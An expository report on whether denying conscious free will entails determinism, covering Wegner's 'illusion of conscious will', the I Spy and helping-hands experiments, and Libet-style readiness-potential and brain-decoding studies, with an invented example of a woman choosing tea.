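# Conscious and Unconscious Free Will: Whether Denying Conscious Free Will Entails Determinism

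## Free will, determinism and conscious will: the terms and the question

Free will is the kind of control over decisions and actions that people usually think moral responsibility requires. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether anyone has it. They have mostly worried about the threat from determinism, the thesis that the past together with the laws of nature leaves only one possible future. In the 1980s, laboratory experiments raised a different worry, that the conscious decision to act may not be what produces the action. Many people take this as a denial of free will, and some take it as evidence for determinism. These ideas are easy to confuse, but an example of a very small decision is enough to distinguish them.

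Ruth is choosing between tea and coffee one morning. She slept badly, which is a reason to have coffee, but coffee has been giving her headaches. She thinks for a few seconds, decides on tea and fills the kettle. It seems to her that she could have chosen coffee, and that her decision made her hand move.

### Free will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) deliberately defines free will broadly, as "a significant kind of control over one's actions". The hard part is specifying which kind. Most philosophers do so in terms of responsibility, as does the entry on free will in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which defines it as the control people need to be blameworthy or praiseworthy for what they do.

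Suppose Ruth pours the last of the milk into her tea, knowing that her flatmate was saving it. *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing* (Björnsson and Pereboom, 2014) describes the sort of responsibility at stake, which philosophers call basic desert. If Ruth is responsible in this sense, she deserves her flatmate's indignation just because she took the milk and understood that it was wrong, whether or not a scolding would improve her. Someone who thinks that nobody has free will can still ask Ruth why she did it and expect an apology and a new carton. But they give up the idea that she deserves the indignation regardless of what good it does.

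### Determinism and its denial

Determinism is a claim about the whole world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, it requires that the world have a definite state at any given time and that there be laws of nature that hold everywhere and always. The world is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws, logically entails its state at every later time.

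In the encyclopedia's example, a man called Ted goes to the fridge for a beer. Suppose he goes because the game is on, he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this one and he is a bit thirsty. Those causes look like Ted's reasons for going, and hardly anyone would feel threatened by them. But if determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature also entail that Ted gets his beer, as they do for Ruth and her tea, and neither person had any say in that state or those laws.

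Determinism is different from fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. If Ruth were fated to drink tea, she would end up with tea even if she decided on coffee. In a deterministic world, by contrast, her deliberation can be part of how the past causes her to drink tea, and she would have made a different drink if her preferences had been different.

Indeterminism is the denial of determinism. *Free will without consciousness?* (Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the view that for some events, no set of causes guarantees that they happen rather than some alternative. A single undetermined event anywhere, even one that affects nobody's choices, would make determinism false, so indeterminism by itself implies very little about Ruth.

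### Caused, predictable, determined

A lot of confusion in this area comes from treating these three words as if they meant the same.

A cause can raise the probability of its effect without guaranteeing it. Suppose Ruth drinks coffee on 30 per cent of mornings after a good night's sleep and on 80 per cent after a bad one. If the lack of sleep makes the difference, then when she drinks coffee after a bad night, it is natural to say that the bad night caused it, even though she has tea after one bad night in five. In *Causality and determination*, the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (2002) argued that the meaning of "cause" allows this. To call something an effect is to say that it derives from its cause, and whether it had to follow is a further question.

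(Raising the probability isn't all there is to causing. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, and barometers don't cause storms. Low air pressure is behind both. This will matter shortly.)

"Determined" is a much stronger word. If determinism is true, P(coffee | H and L) is either 1 or 0 every morning, where H is the complete state of the world at some earlier time and L is the laws of nature. The 80 per cent figure is compatible with this, because a bad night is only a tiny part of H, and the rest of H might settle whether she has coffee each time. The figure is equally compatible with indeterminism, on which there may be nothing further that settles it, so Ruth's breakfast statistics can't show which view is right.

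Predictability is also distinct from determinism, because it depends on what someone can know. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the most famous illustration of determinism in terms of prediction: an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature at one instant, and could do the calculations, would find nothing uncertain, past or future. The illustration is misleading because no real predictor is in that position. In a chaotic system, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones, the laws can determine everything that happens even though no finite observer can reliably predict it. Conversely, Ruth's flatmate may be able to guess her drink nine times out of ten even if nothing guarantees her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for predictors like human beings, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at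 all".

### The positions on free will and determinism

Compatibilism is the view that free will and determinism can both be true. The Stoics thought that causes determine every human choice, and one of them, Chrysippus, held that an action is still up to you when it comes about through your own choice among the options as you see them and nothing external forces you. Ruth's choice of tea clearly meets this condition. For Thomas Hobbes and later compatibilists, to say that she could have had coffee means that she would have made it if she had preferred it. Many compatibilists today appeal instead to reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against acting and to act on them. If Ruth's headaches had stopped last week, she would have noticed and might well have chosen differently, and on this account her freedom consists largely in that sensitivity. Most contemporary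 philosophers seem to be compatibilists, according to a 2009 survey that Björnsson and Pereboom cite.

Incompatibilism is the view that free will and determinism cannot both be true. The usual argument is that if determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature entail that Ruth has tea this morning. For her to have had coffee instead, the distant past or the laws would have had to be different. She controls neither the laws nor the distant past, which happened before she was born, so she could not have had coffee. Incompatibilists grant that she would have made coffee if she had wanted it more, but point out that, given the past and the laws, she couldn't have wanted it more. Compatibilists reply that incompatibilists are treating laws of nature as constraints like coercion or brainwashing, and that being caused to do something is different from being forced to do it.

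Neither compatibilism nor incompatibilism implies that determinism is true, or that it is false. Incompatibilism is only the claim that determinism and free will can't both exist, which leaves open which of them to reject. Some incompatibilists reject free will. Those who believe people have free will, and therefore that some human decisions are undetermined, are called libertarians, a term unrelated here to the political one.

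Libertarianism needs more than some chance in the brain. The philosopher Mark Balaguer (2019), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, imagines a person whose reasons always make the decision she in fact takes extremely probable, say 0.999999, while irrelevant quantum events account for the remaining millionth. Determinism is then false, but chance contributes nothing to her freedom. If Ruth's choice of tea is free in that case, it is free because of her reasons, as a compatibilist would say. A libertarian needs the openness of the decision to help make it hers. Whether chance could do this remains a problem for libertarians, because an undetermined decision can also look like mere luck.

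### Conscious will

The argument so far has been about what caused Ruth's decision, but epiphenomenalism raises a question about what the decision itself causes. Epiphenomenalism is the view that conscious states are effects of brain processes and cause nothing themselves. If this is true, something in Ruth's brain produced both her conscious decision to have tea and the movement of her hand towards the kettle, and the decision contributed nothing to the movement. Her decision would be like a falling barometer before a storm, which reliably indicates that the storm is coming but doesn't help cause it.

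Epiphenomenalism has a broad version and a narrower one. Some philosophers have argued on general grounds that if physical events always have sufficient physical causes, the mind as such has nothing left to cause. This would apply to pains and beliefs as well as decisions, and no brain scan could settle it. Eddy Nahmias (2010), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will*, distinguishes this from what he calls modular epiphenomenalism, the view that conscious intentions have a basis in the brain, as everything mental does, but the brain activity underlying them does not produce the action. Instead, separate, unconscious activity produces both the action and the conscious intention. Experiments can provide evidence for or against this version because it is a claim about how brains are wired.

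Nadine Elzein (2020), in *Free Will & Empirical Arguments for Epiphenomenalism*, complains, fairly, that writers in this field often use the term "conscious will" but seldom define it. Sometimes they mean a feeling, such as Ruth's sense of making her hand move, and sometimes they mean causation, where her conscious intention actually moves her hand. In this report, "conscious will" means the causation. Nobody in the debate doubts that Ruth has the feeling.

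The sentence "there is no conscious free will" can mean two different things. It can mean that conscious intentions do not cause actions, so that when Ruth decided on tea and filled the kettle, her decision had nothing to do with her filling it. It can also mean that conscious intentions do cause actions, but not freely. In that case, Ruth's decision did lead her to fill the kettle, but she lacked the control that free will requires. Björnsson and Pereboom find both ideas in current arguments that free will is an illusion. They trace the first to experiments in psychology and neuroscience. The second comes mostly from philosophers, and those who defend it often add that people lack this control whether or not determinism is true.

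This report is mainly about the claim that conscious intentions do not cause actions. Its best-known defender was the Harvard social psychologist Daniel Wegner (1948–2013), who argued for it in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). Richard Holton, in his MIT lecture notes *Free Will VI* (2009), reduces the book to the idea that the process that causes an action also causes the conscious willing of it, and the willing does not cause the action. Wegner's book is the central case partly because it brings together far more psychological evidence for this idea than a single experiment could. Wegner also described his own approach as deterministic, so readers can easily think he had disproved free will and established determinism at once.

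### Three claims and a chain of inference

There are three claims here:

1. Conscious will does not cause action.
2. Nobody has free will.
3. Determinism is true.

Whether Ruth's intention moved her hand is a question for psychology and neuroscience, while determinism is a question for physics, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Whether anybody has free will depends partly on both sorts of facts and partly on what free will requires, which experiments alone cannot settle. Balaguer distinguishes arguments from determinism, which concern a decision's causes, from arguments from epiphenomenalism, which concern its effects.

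People still infer (2) from (1) and (3) from (2), usually without explaining how. The first inference requires a premise connecting free will with consciousness. Nahmias supplies an obvious candidate, that free will requires a person's actions to properly derive from her conscious reasoning, decisions and intentions. If that is right, and no action ever derives from them, nobody acts freely. Mudrik and colleagues make a related point about epiphenomenalism in general. If our wills have no effects, we never act as a result of free will, even if the will itself is free.

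The step from (2) to (3) needs a different premise, that only determinism could leave people without free will. Few writers state this outright, but some come close. The psychologist John Bargh, whom Nahmias quotes, wrote that the question whether free will exists "boils down to whether *undetermined choices* of action exist". If free will is the same thing as undetermined choice, then denying that anyone has it means holding that every choice is determined, which is determinism about choices.

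The ambiguity of the word "determinism" also lets people move directly from (1) to (3). Nahmias observes that scientists who announce the end of free will tend to use the word to mean mechanism, the view that the parts of the brain, their organisation and their interactions fully explain mental life. In that sense, it is natural to call Wegner's theory a form of determinism, since it replaces Ruth's conscious decision with mechanisms she knows nothing about. Whether those mechanisms leave only one possible future is a separate question, to be considered after whether Wegner was right about the conscious decision.

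## Wegner's case that conscious will is an illusion

Wegner divided "conscious will" into the phenomenal will, which is the feeling of willing an action, and the empirical will, which is the actual causal relation between a person's conscious thoughts and her actions. If Ruth reports that she had no feeling of willing an action, nobody is in a position to correct her, but she has no such authority on whether her thoughts caused it. To find out whether the thought of tea helped to move her hand, a psychologist would have to check that such thoughts and movements go together, and then rule out other causes that might produce both.

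### Doing something and feeling that one is doing it

If the feeling of conscious will were simply the direct experience of causing an action, people would feel that they were acting whenever they acted, and never otherwise. Wegner pointed out that people can act or not act, with or without the feeling, and that all four combinations occur.

| | Ruth feels that she is doing it | Ruth does not feel that she is doing it |
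|---|---|---|
| She does it | Normal voluntary action: she fills the kettle | Automatism: she pushes the pointer on a Ouija board and thinks a spirit is moving it |
| She does not do it | Illusion of control: she presses a dead lift button, the lift happens to come, and she thinks she called it | Normal inaction: she sits still while her flatmate fills the kettle |

Illusions of control are common with machines and games of chance. Wegner and Wheatley's *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) cites a study in which people who had a run of early successes at predicting a chance event tended to think they controlled it.

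Automatisms matter more to Wegner's argument, and he collected many examples. In table-turning, a craze of the mid-nineteenth century, people sat around a table with their hands on it and waited for spirits to move it. Tables did move, sometimes so fast that the sitters could barely keep up, and the sitters were sure they weren't pushing. The physicist Michael Faraday placed force-measuring devices between the sitters' hands and the table and found that their hands were pushing it.

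In facilitated communication, trained helpers held the hands of people with autism or cerebral palsy at a keyboard, and people who had never spoken seemed to type long, meaningful reports. The philosopher Alfred Mele recounts in *Free Will and Science* that the helpers were writing the messages themselves without realising it. Wegner and a colleague reproduced something similar with students. Each student heard easy yes-or-no questions and tried to sense the answers in the fingers of a partner, whose hand rested on the student's own. The partner was working for the experimenters and heard no questions. The students still gave the right answer 87 per cent of the time, and they credited the partner with 37 per cent of the influence on their answers.

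Alien hand syndrome often follows damage to the frontal lobe. One patient was playing draughts when his left hand made a move he did not want. He corrected it with his right hand, but his left hand made the same move again.

Not all of these actions are as clearly voluntary as Wegner made them sound. Wegner and Wheatley call behaviour voluntary if a person can start or stop it in response to instructions or rewards. Table-turning passes this test, since the sitters can lift their hands when asked. Alien hand movements probably don't pass it. Another patient slept with her arm tied down because her hand would grab at her throat. She made complicated movements without feeling that she willed them, but perhaps she didn't will them, in which case her experience was accurate.

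### Apparent mental causation

Wegner explained both kinds of mismatch with one theory. According to the theory of apparent mental causation, people feel that they willed an action when they interpret their own earlier thought as its cause. Applied to Ruth, it works like this:

1. An unconscious process in her brain produces the movement of her hand.
2. An unconscious process, which may or may not have links to the one behind the movement, produces her conscious thought of making tea.
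3. She is aware of the thought and then of the movement, but not of the processes behind them.
4. She infers that the thought caused the movement, without noticing that she is inferring anything, and so she feels that she willed it.

Something else could be causing both the thought and the action, as with the barometer and the storm. Wegner and Wheatley argued that the thought need not cause the action, because Ruth would have the same feeling whether or not it did. They did not claim to have ruled out that it does.

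They illustrate the inference with a case in which you look at a tree in a park on a windless day, get the idea that a particular branch is about to move, and see it move. You look away, look back, have the same idea, and it moves again. Before long, they think, you would feel that you were moving the branch. They believe the same thing happens with people's own arms and legs, when an idea of what the arm will do comes to mind, the arm does it, and people perceive that they willed it.

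The theory sets three conditions for the feeling that you willed the branch to move, and the feeling would easily be lost if any of them failed. The first, priority, is that the thought must come before the movement, and not too long before. If the branch moved first, you would only be noticing it. Likewise, if a woman thought of emptying a bowl of soup over her boss's head, forgot about it, and did it days later at a dinner party without another thought, she would hardly feel that she had willed it. Wegner and Wheatley guess that the limit is between three seconds, after which attention tends to wander, and thirty, about as long as people can hold something in mind without rehearsing it.

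Consistency requires that the thought match what happens. If you think of the branch and a nearby chicken falls over, you won't feel that you made it fall. Wegner and Wheatley use this to explain dowsing, in which people look for water with a forked stick. A slight turn of the wrists can make the stick swing sharply up or down. The dowser can't see how the turn caused the swing, so the stick seems to move by itself.

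The remaining condition, exclusivity, is that there is no other apparent cause, such as a lumberjack at the foot of the tree. People under hypnosis often report that their arm moved without their willing it, even though they had a clear idea of what it was about to do. On this theory, that is because the hypnotist's words seem to be the real cause and people's own thoughts seem only to repeat them.

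The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2004), in *The self is virtual, the will is not illusory*, doubts that the branch would feel like a limb. If a branch moved every time he thought of its moving, he expects he would have the eerie sensation that something was reading his mind. The philosopher Jing Zhu (2004), in *Is conscious will an illusion?*, argues that inferring causation can't be the whole source of the feeling of doing something, because people also infer causation when they see one billiard ball hit another, and that doesn't give them the feeling. Zhu thinks the feeling also comes from trying. Someone heaving at a box that is too heavy for her can see that it isn't moving, so her thought has no successful action to match, but she still feels that she is doing something.

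These objections seem right to me as far as the feeling goes, and later research points the same way.

 

*Schizotypy and the vicarious experience of agency* (Moore, Tang and Cioffi, 2020) describes a growing consensus that the sense of agency draws both on the brain's internal signals for controlling movement and on outside cues of the kind Wegner emphasised. The inference Wegner described is probably one of several sources of that sense.

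### Previews and the compass

If thoughts like Ruth's do not cause her actions, it is odd that they predict them so well. Wegner's answer was that they are previews. He compared intentions to the turn signals on a car, which reliably come before a turn and are useful to everyone nearby, but do not turn the wheels. People get along better when they can announce what they are about to do, and he thought this might be what the previews are for. (The comparison works only if one ignores the driver, who normally signals because she intends to turn.)

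Wegner thought the feeling of will had a different function. He compared it to a compass, which the pilot consults but which does not steer the ship. The feeling marks certain events as one's own doing, so Ruth can remember that she put the kettle on. Wegner called it an authorship emotion and thought that people's sense of responsibility depends on it. On this view, Ruth feels guilty about the milk partly because she felt herself pour it.

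### The I Spy experiment

If the theory is right, putting the right thought in people's heads at the right time should give them some feeling of having willed an action that somebody else performed. Wegner and Wheatley tried this with 51 students. Each was paired with a confederate, who posed as another student but worked for the experimenters. The two put their fingertips on a square board on top of a computer mouse and moved it in slow circles, which moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty small toys.

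About every thirty seconds, the pair were to stop, and each then rated the stop on a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop". Through headphones, the student heard a word such as "swan" and a burst of music that signalled when to stop. The confederate secretly heard instructions instead, which on four of the trials were to steer to a particular object, such as the swan, and stop there. The student heard the matching word at one of four times: thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

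Students gave higher ratings of intention when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after. This is what the priority condition predicts. The confederate forced the stop in every case, so who caused the stop can't explain the difference in ratings.

The result is easy to overstate, though, because the students had their fingers on the board and were helping to move it, so they may have been rating their part in a joint action. Even the lowest rating describes something a person does, since allowing a stop is a way of going along with it. Hearing the word "swan" is also not the same as intending to stop on the swan. Mele makes this point about Wegner's definition of an intention as, roughly, an idea of what one is about to do that comes to mind just before one does it. A driver who thinks "Oh no! I'm going to hit that car" has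 such an idea but doesn't intend to hit the car.

### The helping-hands experiments

In 2004, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman reported an experiment in *Vicarious Agency* that removed the joint action. A student wearing a smock stood in front of a mirror with her arms out of sight at her sides. Another person stood hidden behind her and reached forward through the sleeves, so that this person's gloved hands appeared where hers should have been. The hidden person then followed recorded instructions, such as to wave hello or give the OK sign, which some students also heard. Afterwards, the students rated how much they had felt that they were controlling the arms and consciously willing them to move, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

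The first experiment used 33 pairs of students, the second 137 students and the third 123. The average ratings of control were as follows.

| What the student heard or did | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 2.05 | 1.74 | 1.82 |
| Matching instructions, at the same time as the helper | 3.00 | 2.46 | 2.02 |
| Instructions that did not match | – | 1.77 | – |
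| Matching instructions, three seconds early | – | – | 2.55 |
| Matching instructions, three seconds late | – | – | 1.71 |
| Matching instructions, while making small copies of the movements | – | – | 2.87 |
| Matching instructions, while tapping her legs | – | – | 2.32 |

The pattern fits the theory. Knowing in advance what the hands would do raised the ratings, while instructions that came late or did not match the movements made no difference. Copying the movements raised the ratings further, which suggests that signals from a person's own muscles also matter. Students who tapped their legs instead still gave somewhat higher ratings than those without a preview, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

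The second experiment included a bodily measure, in case the students were telling the experimenters what they wanted to hear. The helper snapped a rubber band against one wrist before and after the movements, while a device measured the student's skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Everyone reacted to the first snap, but only the students who had heard matching instructions reacted as strongly to the second. The strength of a student's reaction was unrelated to how much control she reported, so the reactions to the second snap may not mean that these students had come to feel that the hands were partly theirs.

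No group's average came near 4, the middle of the scale. The students knew that the hands belonged to someone else, and Wegner and colleagues say that the previews produced no radical transformation. The replication within the series is also less clear-cut than it looks. In the third experiment, the basic effect, with students hearing the instructions at the same time as the helper, shrank to a fifth of a point, in ratings with a standard deviation of about one. The overall effect was statistically significant because the analysis pooled that condition with the three other preview conditions. The experiments show that a well-timed thought can slightly increase the feeling of control, but not that people readily mistake a stranger's actions for their own.

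### Whether the feeling is a direct readout of causation

Wegner considered milder titles for his book, such as *The Experience of Conscious Will*, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned him that "illusion" was a fighting word. Dennett was right, and readers disagreed about what Wegner meant. Some took him to mean that the feeling of willing does not directly reveal what causes an action. Others took him to mean that the feeling does not cause the action, or even that conscious intentions never cause actions. The evidence supports these three claims to very different degrees.

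Wegner's case is strongest for the claim that the feeling of willing an action does not directly reveal what caused it, which is also the claim he defended most consistently. He wrote in *The mind's best trick* that experiences of will "might not reflect direct perceptions of conscious thought causing action". He later explained the illusion by comparing a tree falling into a pond with a person diving in. Nobody supposes that the tree's fall has knowledge of itself, but when the diver reports that she consciously willed her dive, people treat her report as privileged information from inside the mechanism. For Wegner, the illusion is the belief that having the experience is enough to tell us how our minds cause our actions.

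The I Spy results support this claim because the ratings changed with the timing of a word even though the cause of the stop did not. Facilitated communication also supports it, because the helpers were typing but sincerely thought they weren't.

Ainslie accepts most of these findings but thinks Wegner reads too much into them. The moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead, but it is still real and people still see it. Likewise, a sense that sometimes misleads people about their actions may still be a way of perceiving those actions.

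In reply to critics who made this sort of argument, Wegner wrote that exceptions invalidate rules rather than prove them. His example was that if the earth orbited a Wal-Mart in Duluth for one Wednesday, that would disprove the theory that it orbits the sun. He thought that if the feeling of will came from the causation itself, it should always be right. If it were sometimes wrong, the mind would need one system to produce actions with authentic feelings of will, another to produce actions with false ones, and a third to decide between them. He found it simpler to suppose that one system produces actions and a separate one estimates who performed them.

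This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the feeling of will is infallible, but it does little against Ainslie, who never said it was. The same visual system can get most things right and still produce illusions. Wegner granted in the same reply that his estimating system, too, gets things right much of the time. So the feeling of will can be fallible and indirect and still be decent evidence, on an ordinary morning, that Ruth filled the kettle because she meant to.

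### Whether the feeling causes the action

On Wegner's theory, the feeling of willing an action comes from comparing a thought with the action that follows, so it arrives too late to cause that action. Automatisms provide some independent support, since in them people do complicated things without the feeling. The feeling is therefore unnecessary for those actions, although it might still contribute to others.

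However, the feeling can affect what people do next. Wegner compares it to a compass, and Zhu points out that a compass is part of how a ship is controlled. The needle does not turn the rudder, but if it sticks, the ship goes off course. Ainslie makes the same point about a thermometer in a thermostat. He also thinks that monitoring oneself is central to keeping resolutions. Suppose Ruth has resolved to give up coffee. If she gives in on a bad morning, she will notice, and she will have less reason to expect to hold out on the next one. Knowing that each choice is a test case for later ones helps her resist.

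Wegner agreed that the feeling of conscious will can affect later actions. Someone who feels that she hurt a friend on purpose may apologise and behave differently in future, and he said that the feeling is therefore not a useless by-product. He thought that his disagreement with Ainslie was mostly about definitions. If so, there is little dispute that the feeling probably does not cause the action it accompanies but often helps to cause later ones.

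None of this settles whether Ruth's intention causes her to make tea. The intention and the feeling of having willed the action are different mental states, and the intention could help cause the action even if the feeling does not.

### Whether conscious intentions ever cause actions

Wegner sometimes wrote as though he had shown that conscious thoughts don't cause actions. He called intentions mere previews, and Mele quotes his statement that the real causal mechanisms behind behaviour "are never present in consciousness". But when a commentator complained that he had ruled out mental events as causes of action, Wegner answered, "I never said never." He insisted that his theory was about the experience of will, not the relation between thought and action. He had found it useful in his own research to assume that thoughts cause actions in many ways, and he allowed that experiments might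 one day prove that conscious thoughts do.

Wegner's evidence can support only the modest position. In the I Spy and helping-hands experiments, someone else determined the action while the experimenters varied the participant's thoughts and measured her feeling of willing it. This is a sensible way to study where the feeling comes from. But to find out whether intentions cause actions, researchers would need to vary people's intentions and see whether their actions changed.

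The catalogue of automatisms and illusions does not fill the gap. Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, argues that Wegner has found exceptions to a rule and mistaken them for the rule. The fact that an action can happen without a conscious intention does not show that the intention is irrelevant when it is there. (Lawns can get wet without rain, and rain still wets them.)

Wegner also argued, more ambitiously, that automatisms might reveal how all action works. Perhaps the same unconscious processes produce everything people do, with a feeling of will added in some cases. He wrote that either automatisms or actions that feel willed must be oddities. Nahmias suggests that automatisms may instead differ from ordinary actions precisely because conscious intention plays no part in producing them. Wegner's examples fit both readings, and Nahmias complains that Wegner offers no brain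 data on automatisms that could decide between them. Mele questions why we should have to choose between Wegner's two options. When someone decides to write a letter, automatic processes place her fingers on the keys, but this is no reason to think that her decision had nothing to do with the letter.

Some of Wegner's other research counts against the strong claim. In his well-known studies of thought suppression, people who tried not to think about a white bear thought about it more. Nahmias observes that the conscious goal seems to make a difference here, although the effect is the opposite of the one intended.

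The strong claim looks weakest for plans. Mele distinguishes proximal intentions, which are about what to do right now, from distal intentions, which are about what to do later. Ruth's intention to fill the kettle is proximal. If she decided on Sunday to buy decaffeinated tea on Tuesday, that intention was distal. Nearly all of Wegner's evidence concerns the moments just before an action. Nahmias thinks this leaves out deliberating, making plans and carrying them out over time, where conscious thought most obviously matters. A pianist does not consciously will each finger movement during a concert, but she consciously decided to learn the piece and practised it for months so that she wouldn't have to.

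Experiments also suggest that conscious plans change behaviour. Psychologists use the term "implementation intention" for a plan that ties an action to a particular time, place or trigger. They ask some people to specify when and where they will do something, and then compare how many of them do it with people who made no such plan. Mele thinks there is powerful evidence that some conscious distal intentions help to produce actions. Wegner and Wheatley cite the idea behind this research, that a person who plans to go when the light turns green may then go automatically, with no further thought and no feeling of will. They use it to show that long-range planning need not produce that feeling. But if the plan is why she goes, then a conscious intention caused her action without any feeling of will.

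A defender of the strong claim could say that an unconscious version of the plan caused the action and that the person would have acted the same way without being conscious of the plan. Wegner made a similar but milder remark, that nobody had fully demonstrated that conscious thought is causally necessary for action. That may be true, but a cause does not have to be necessary. In Mele's example, Sally's mother drives her to school and she arrives at eight. If her mother had not driven her, her father would have, and she would have arrived at the same time, but her mother's driving still caused her to get there. Similarly, showing that an unconscious plan could have replaced Ruth's conscious plan would not show that her conscious plan had no effect.

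The idea that the conscious intention is a late by-product is more plausible for proximal intentions, such as Ruth's intention to reach for the kettle as she reaches for it. Wegner also had support for this idea from the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet's finding that brain activity begins before people report deciding to move. Wegner said that his theory of the feeling of conscious will did not depend on Libet's results. The claim that proximal intentions do not cause actions depends on them much more, because the I Spy and helping-hands experiments did not test that claim.

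## Brain activity before a conscious decision

In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that a slow change in brain voltage begins a second or more before people move of their own accord. They recorded it with electrodes on the scalp and named it the readiness potential. Libet found that length of time surprising. When Ruth reaches for the kettle, it doesn't seem to her that she decided to do so a second earlier. But if she decides after the readiness potential begins, her brain apparently starts preparing to move her hand before she knows she wants to.

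### Libet's experiment

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tried to find out which comes first. They studied six college students, although they could use little of the data from one of them. Each trial went like this:

1. The student watched a spot of light travel around a clock face once every 2.56 seconds, about 25 times as fast as an ordinary second hand.
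2. After the spot had gone around once, she flicked her right wrist or fingers whenever she felt like it. For most of the sessions, Libet asked the students to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to move.
3. She noted where the spot was when she first became aware of wanting to move, and reported its position a few seconds later.
4. Meanwhile, electrodes on her scalp recorded the voltage, and electrodes on her forearm registered the moment the muscle became active.

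The readiness potential is too faint to measure reliably in a single movement. Libet therefore lined up the recordings of forty movements by the moment the muscle became active and averaged them. In some trials he asked the students to note when they became aware of moving, instead of when they became aware of wishing to move.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series where the student sometimes planned roughly when to move | 1,025 ms |
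| Readiness potential begins, in most series where every movement was spontaneous | 535 ms |
| Student becomes aware of wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Student becomes aware of moving | 86 ms |

Libet usually rounded the second figure to 550 milliseconds. So the readiness potential for a spontaneous movement typically began about 350 milliseconds before the student was aware of wanting to move. It came first in all 37 series of movements, although in five of them the average gap was only 87 milliseconds.

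To check how well people can time their own experiences, Libet also gave the students faint pulses on the hand at random moments and asked when they felt them. On average, they placed the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early. If they made the same error about their wishes, the wish occurred about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which widens the gap between the brain activity and the wish.

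Libet concluded that the brain "'decides' to initiate or, at the least, prepare to initiate the act" before the person is aware of any decision. Deciding to act is very different from preparing to act, since Ruth's brain may prepare for many things that she never does.

Later experiments cast doubt on the students' reports. Lavazza (2016), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, describes one in which people pressed a button and heard a tone between 5 and 60 milliseconds later. The later the tone, the later they said they had intended to press. In another, researchers stimulated part of the brain with a magnetic pulse 200 milliseconds after a movement, and people then reported an earlier intention. The pulse couldn't have changed when the intention formed, so people must partly reconstruct the time afterwards. Shifts as small as the tone delays can't close a gap of 350 milliseconds, but asking people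 only after they have moved may be a larger problem. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, interrupted people at unpredictable moments in a typing task to ask about their experience, and found that conscious intentions emerged more than a second in advance. Typing words differs from flicking a wrist, but Libet's 200 milliseconds may reflect how people remember intentions as much as when they have them.

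### The veto

Libet thought his findings left room for free will. In *Do We Have Free Will?*, Libet (1999) argued that people have time to stop a movement after they become aware of the urge to make it. If the awareness comes 150 milliseconds before the muscle acts, and the last 50 milliseconds are too late for the rest of the cortex to intervene, about 100 milliseconds remain for a veto. On this view, impulses arise unconsciously and people consciously decide which of them to allow. For example, Ruth can stop her hand on its way to the coffee jar even though she can't help wanting coffee. Libet was pleased that this fits ordinary morality, and pointed out that most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do.

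His students said that they sometimes felt an urge and let it pass. He had no recordings of this, because the equipment saved brain activity only when the muscle became active. He therefore asked people to prepare to move at a fixed time and then call it off in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds. A large readiness potential appeared even though they didn't move, so a readiness potential does not commit a person to moving. *Free will beyond confusion* (Schleim, 2026) cites a more recent experiment with a brain-computer interface, in which people could halt a movement if they saw a stop signal at least 200 milliseconds before it. This is good evidence that people can stop late, though they were responding to an external signal.

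One objection is that the veto may also begin unconsciously. Lavazza cites evidence that brain activity precedes the decision to hold back, too. Libet answered this objection by arguing that the factors behind a veto might develop unconsciously but the decision itself need not, and that no experiment had ruled this out.

This looks like special pleading. If earlier brain activity prevents the wish to move from controlling what Ruth does, it should do the same to the veto. And if a veto can control what she does despite its unconscious origins, so can a wish. Libet needed the veto to be an exception only because he assumed that a decision with unconscious origins can't be under conscious control.

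### Predicting choices from brain scans and single neurons

The students in Libet's experiment chose only when to move, so the readiness potential could not have predicted which of several actions they would choose. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues gave people two buttons, one for each index finger. The participants lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, they chose a button and pressed it, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They usually placed the decision within a second of the press.

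The researchers trained a computer program to tell left choices from right choices by the pattern of activity in small regions of the brain. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, contained some information about the choice seven seconds before the reported decision. The scanner measures changes in blood supply, which lag behind neural activity, so the real lead may have been as long as ten seconds. Both figures are far longer than any plausible error in reporting the time of a decision.

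Predictions from the early regions were right only about 50 to 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would have been right half the time. The program could also predict when people would decide, up to five seconds ahead, but mainly from different regions, those involved in preparing movements. In a press release on the German science news service idw, the researchers said they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a choice that these areas have prepared. The early activity could therefore be a slight leaning towards one button. Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019), in *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, found something similar when people chose which of two pictures to imagine. They found information about the choice in brain scans up to eleven seconds beforehand, and concluded that spontaneous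 activity had influenced the choice.

Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, used a much more precise instrument, electrodes that surgeons had already placed in the brains of twelve patients with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures started. The patients watched a clock like Libet's and pressed a key when they felt the urge. Of 760 neurons in the middle of the frontal lobe, 128 fired faster or slower in the last 400 milliseconds before the reported decision. The researchers could predict a decision with more than 80 per cent accuracy from 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, 700 milliseconds before the time the patient reported making it.

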